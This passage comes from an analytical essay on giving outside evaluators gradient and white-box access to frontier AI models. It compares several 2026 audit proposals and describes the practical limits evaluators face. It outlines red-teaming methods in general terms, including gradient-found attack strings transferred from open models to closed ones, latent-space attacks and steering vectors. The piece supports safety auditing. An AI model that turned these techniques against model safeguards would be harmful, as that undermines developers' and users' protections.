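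Casper and colleagues also acknowledge that black-box attacks compete well on language models. People wrote some of the most effective attack prompts by hand. Attackers found other successful attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by running a gradient search on an open model and trying the results on the closed models. Auditors can do the same without gradients from the host, though an attack's failure to transfer is only weak evidence that the hosted model is safe.

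The case for gradients therefore depends more on finding a wider range of attacks than on gradient attacks always being stronger. Gradient searches often find unintelligible strings that a person would be unlikely to try, while many black-box methods find natural-sounding prompts. Auditors can also combine the two approaches by using the result of one search as the starting point for another.

Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, which lets auditors run any analysis they like on the developer's servers but doesn't let them copy the model's weights. In one version, auditors write their code using a mock model and mock data, and the developer then runs it on the real model and data. Because auditors upload their own code, they and the developer don't have to agree on a list of tensors and losses in advance.

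Gradient access does require rules about which results the host may return. Bucknall and Trager claim that comprehensive access to activations makes it fairly easy to infer the weights approximately. This is plausible if the host returns the inputs and outputs of every weight matrix, but it doesn't follow if the host returns only a few activations from the residual stream. Casper and colleagues make the narrower claim that the products of weights and activations may allow someone to reconstruct the weights. They suggest letting developers object to particular requests and having someone else decide. Whoever decides could judge each request by the numbers it would return, instead of banning all gradients.

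### Proposals from 2026

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access to models but doesn't define the term. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels to make the term more concrete. The first provides black-box access. The second adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities, sampling settings and the responses of safety classifiers. The third adds full access to activations, gradients and logits, along with fine-tuning on a custom loss.

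Charnock and colleagues explain gradients only as "training signals", which suggests gradients with respect to weights, but they don't name the tensors or objectives. They explicitly let evaluators change the model's internal states, so a broad reading of the third level would support latent-space attacks and steering vectors.

The middle level, which they call grey-box access, is ambiguous. Under their general definition it can include embeddings and neuron activations, but their list for the level contains neither. They also say grey-box access allows latent-space attacks, which Casper and colleagues reserve for white-box access. An agreement that promised an evaluator only "grey-box access" would leave it unclear whether the evaluator could see any activations.

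*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of whole companies. A second-level audit would last months and use partial access to model internals, while a third-level audit would have white-box access over several years. The paper recommends the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers and estimates that the third might be ready in early 2027 if significant investment starts soon.

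They list gradients among the model internals that a company might share, along with activations, attention patterns and embeddings, but their definition of white-box access mentions only activations, weights and architecture. This omission matters if auditors work through an API, because they can then use only the operations the host has built. Auditors who receive the weights and have enough hardware can compute any gradient themselves.

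| Proposal | Gradients with respect to | Objective | Where gradients appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bucknall and Trager | Model weights | A given loss function | In the taxonomy, but not in the core recommendations |
| Casper and colleagues | Inputs and internal activations | An adversarial objective, otherwise unspecified | White-box and de facto white-box access |
| Charnock and colleagues | Not specified | Not specified | Third of three levels |
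| Brundage and colleagues | Not specified | Not specified | List of model internals, with no level attached |

The two 2026 papers are about how much access evaluators should have, so they understandably don't specify an API in detail. As a result, a developer could satisfy their wording with a service that returns only the weight gradients of a standard training loss. That service wouldn't directly help with attribution patching, and it couldn't be used to train a soft prompt.

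### Access that evaluators have received

Charnock and colleagues reported that, as of January 2026, outside evaluators had not piloted white-box access on closed models. They based their access levels on public information and acknowledged that companies may provide more access than they disclose.

Brundage and colleagues give a similar account. The deepest pilots they knew of combined API testing with some non-public documents, the model's written reasoning, versions of the model with fewer safety restrictions, one staff interview and private statements from the company. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had also tested software for evaluations in secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a processor, but only on small, non-production systems. These accounts include no example of an outside evaluator receiving gradients from a closed frontier model.

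Evaluators would also need enough time to use gradients. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Wu and colleagues used roughly 1,000 runs to choose settings for their steering vectors. At 5 to 8 minutes each, those runs would take three and a half to five and a half days if done one after another. Evaluators with a week would need settings from earlier work or permission to run many jobs at once.

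Unannounced changes to a model would also cause problems. Brundage and colleagues report that providers have updated models during evaluations and switched to weaker or quantized versions when their servers were busy. If the model changed between a forward call and the gradient call that followed, the researcher would combine numbers from two models. A steering vector trained over several days could end up fitted to a model that no longer existed. The host can prevent this by keeping one version available throughout the study and returning its identifier with every answer.

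Brundage and colleagues also want to keep developers from seeing the tests, so that developers can't train their models to pass them. But gradient requests often reveal the test, and the developer has reason to inspect the requests for signs of weight extraction. An independent organization could run the service and check the requests for both sides. Bucknall and Trager suggest a trusted third party as an intermediary between developers and researchers. The developer would still have to trust that party with the model.
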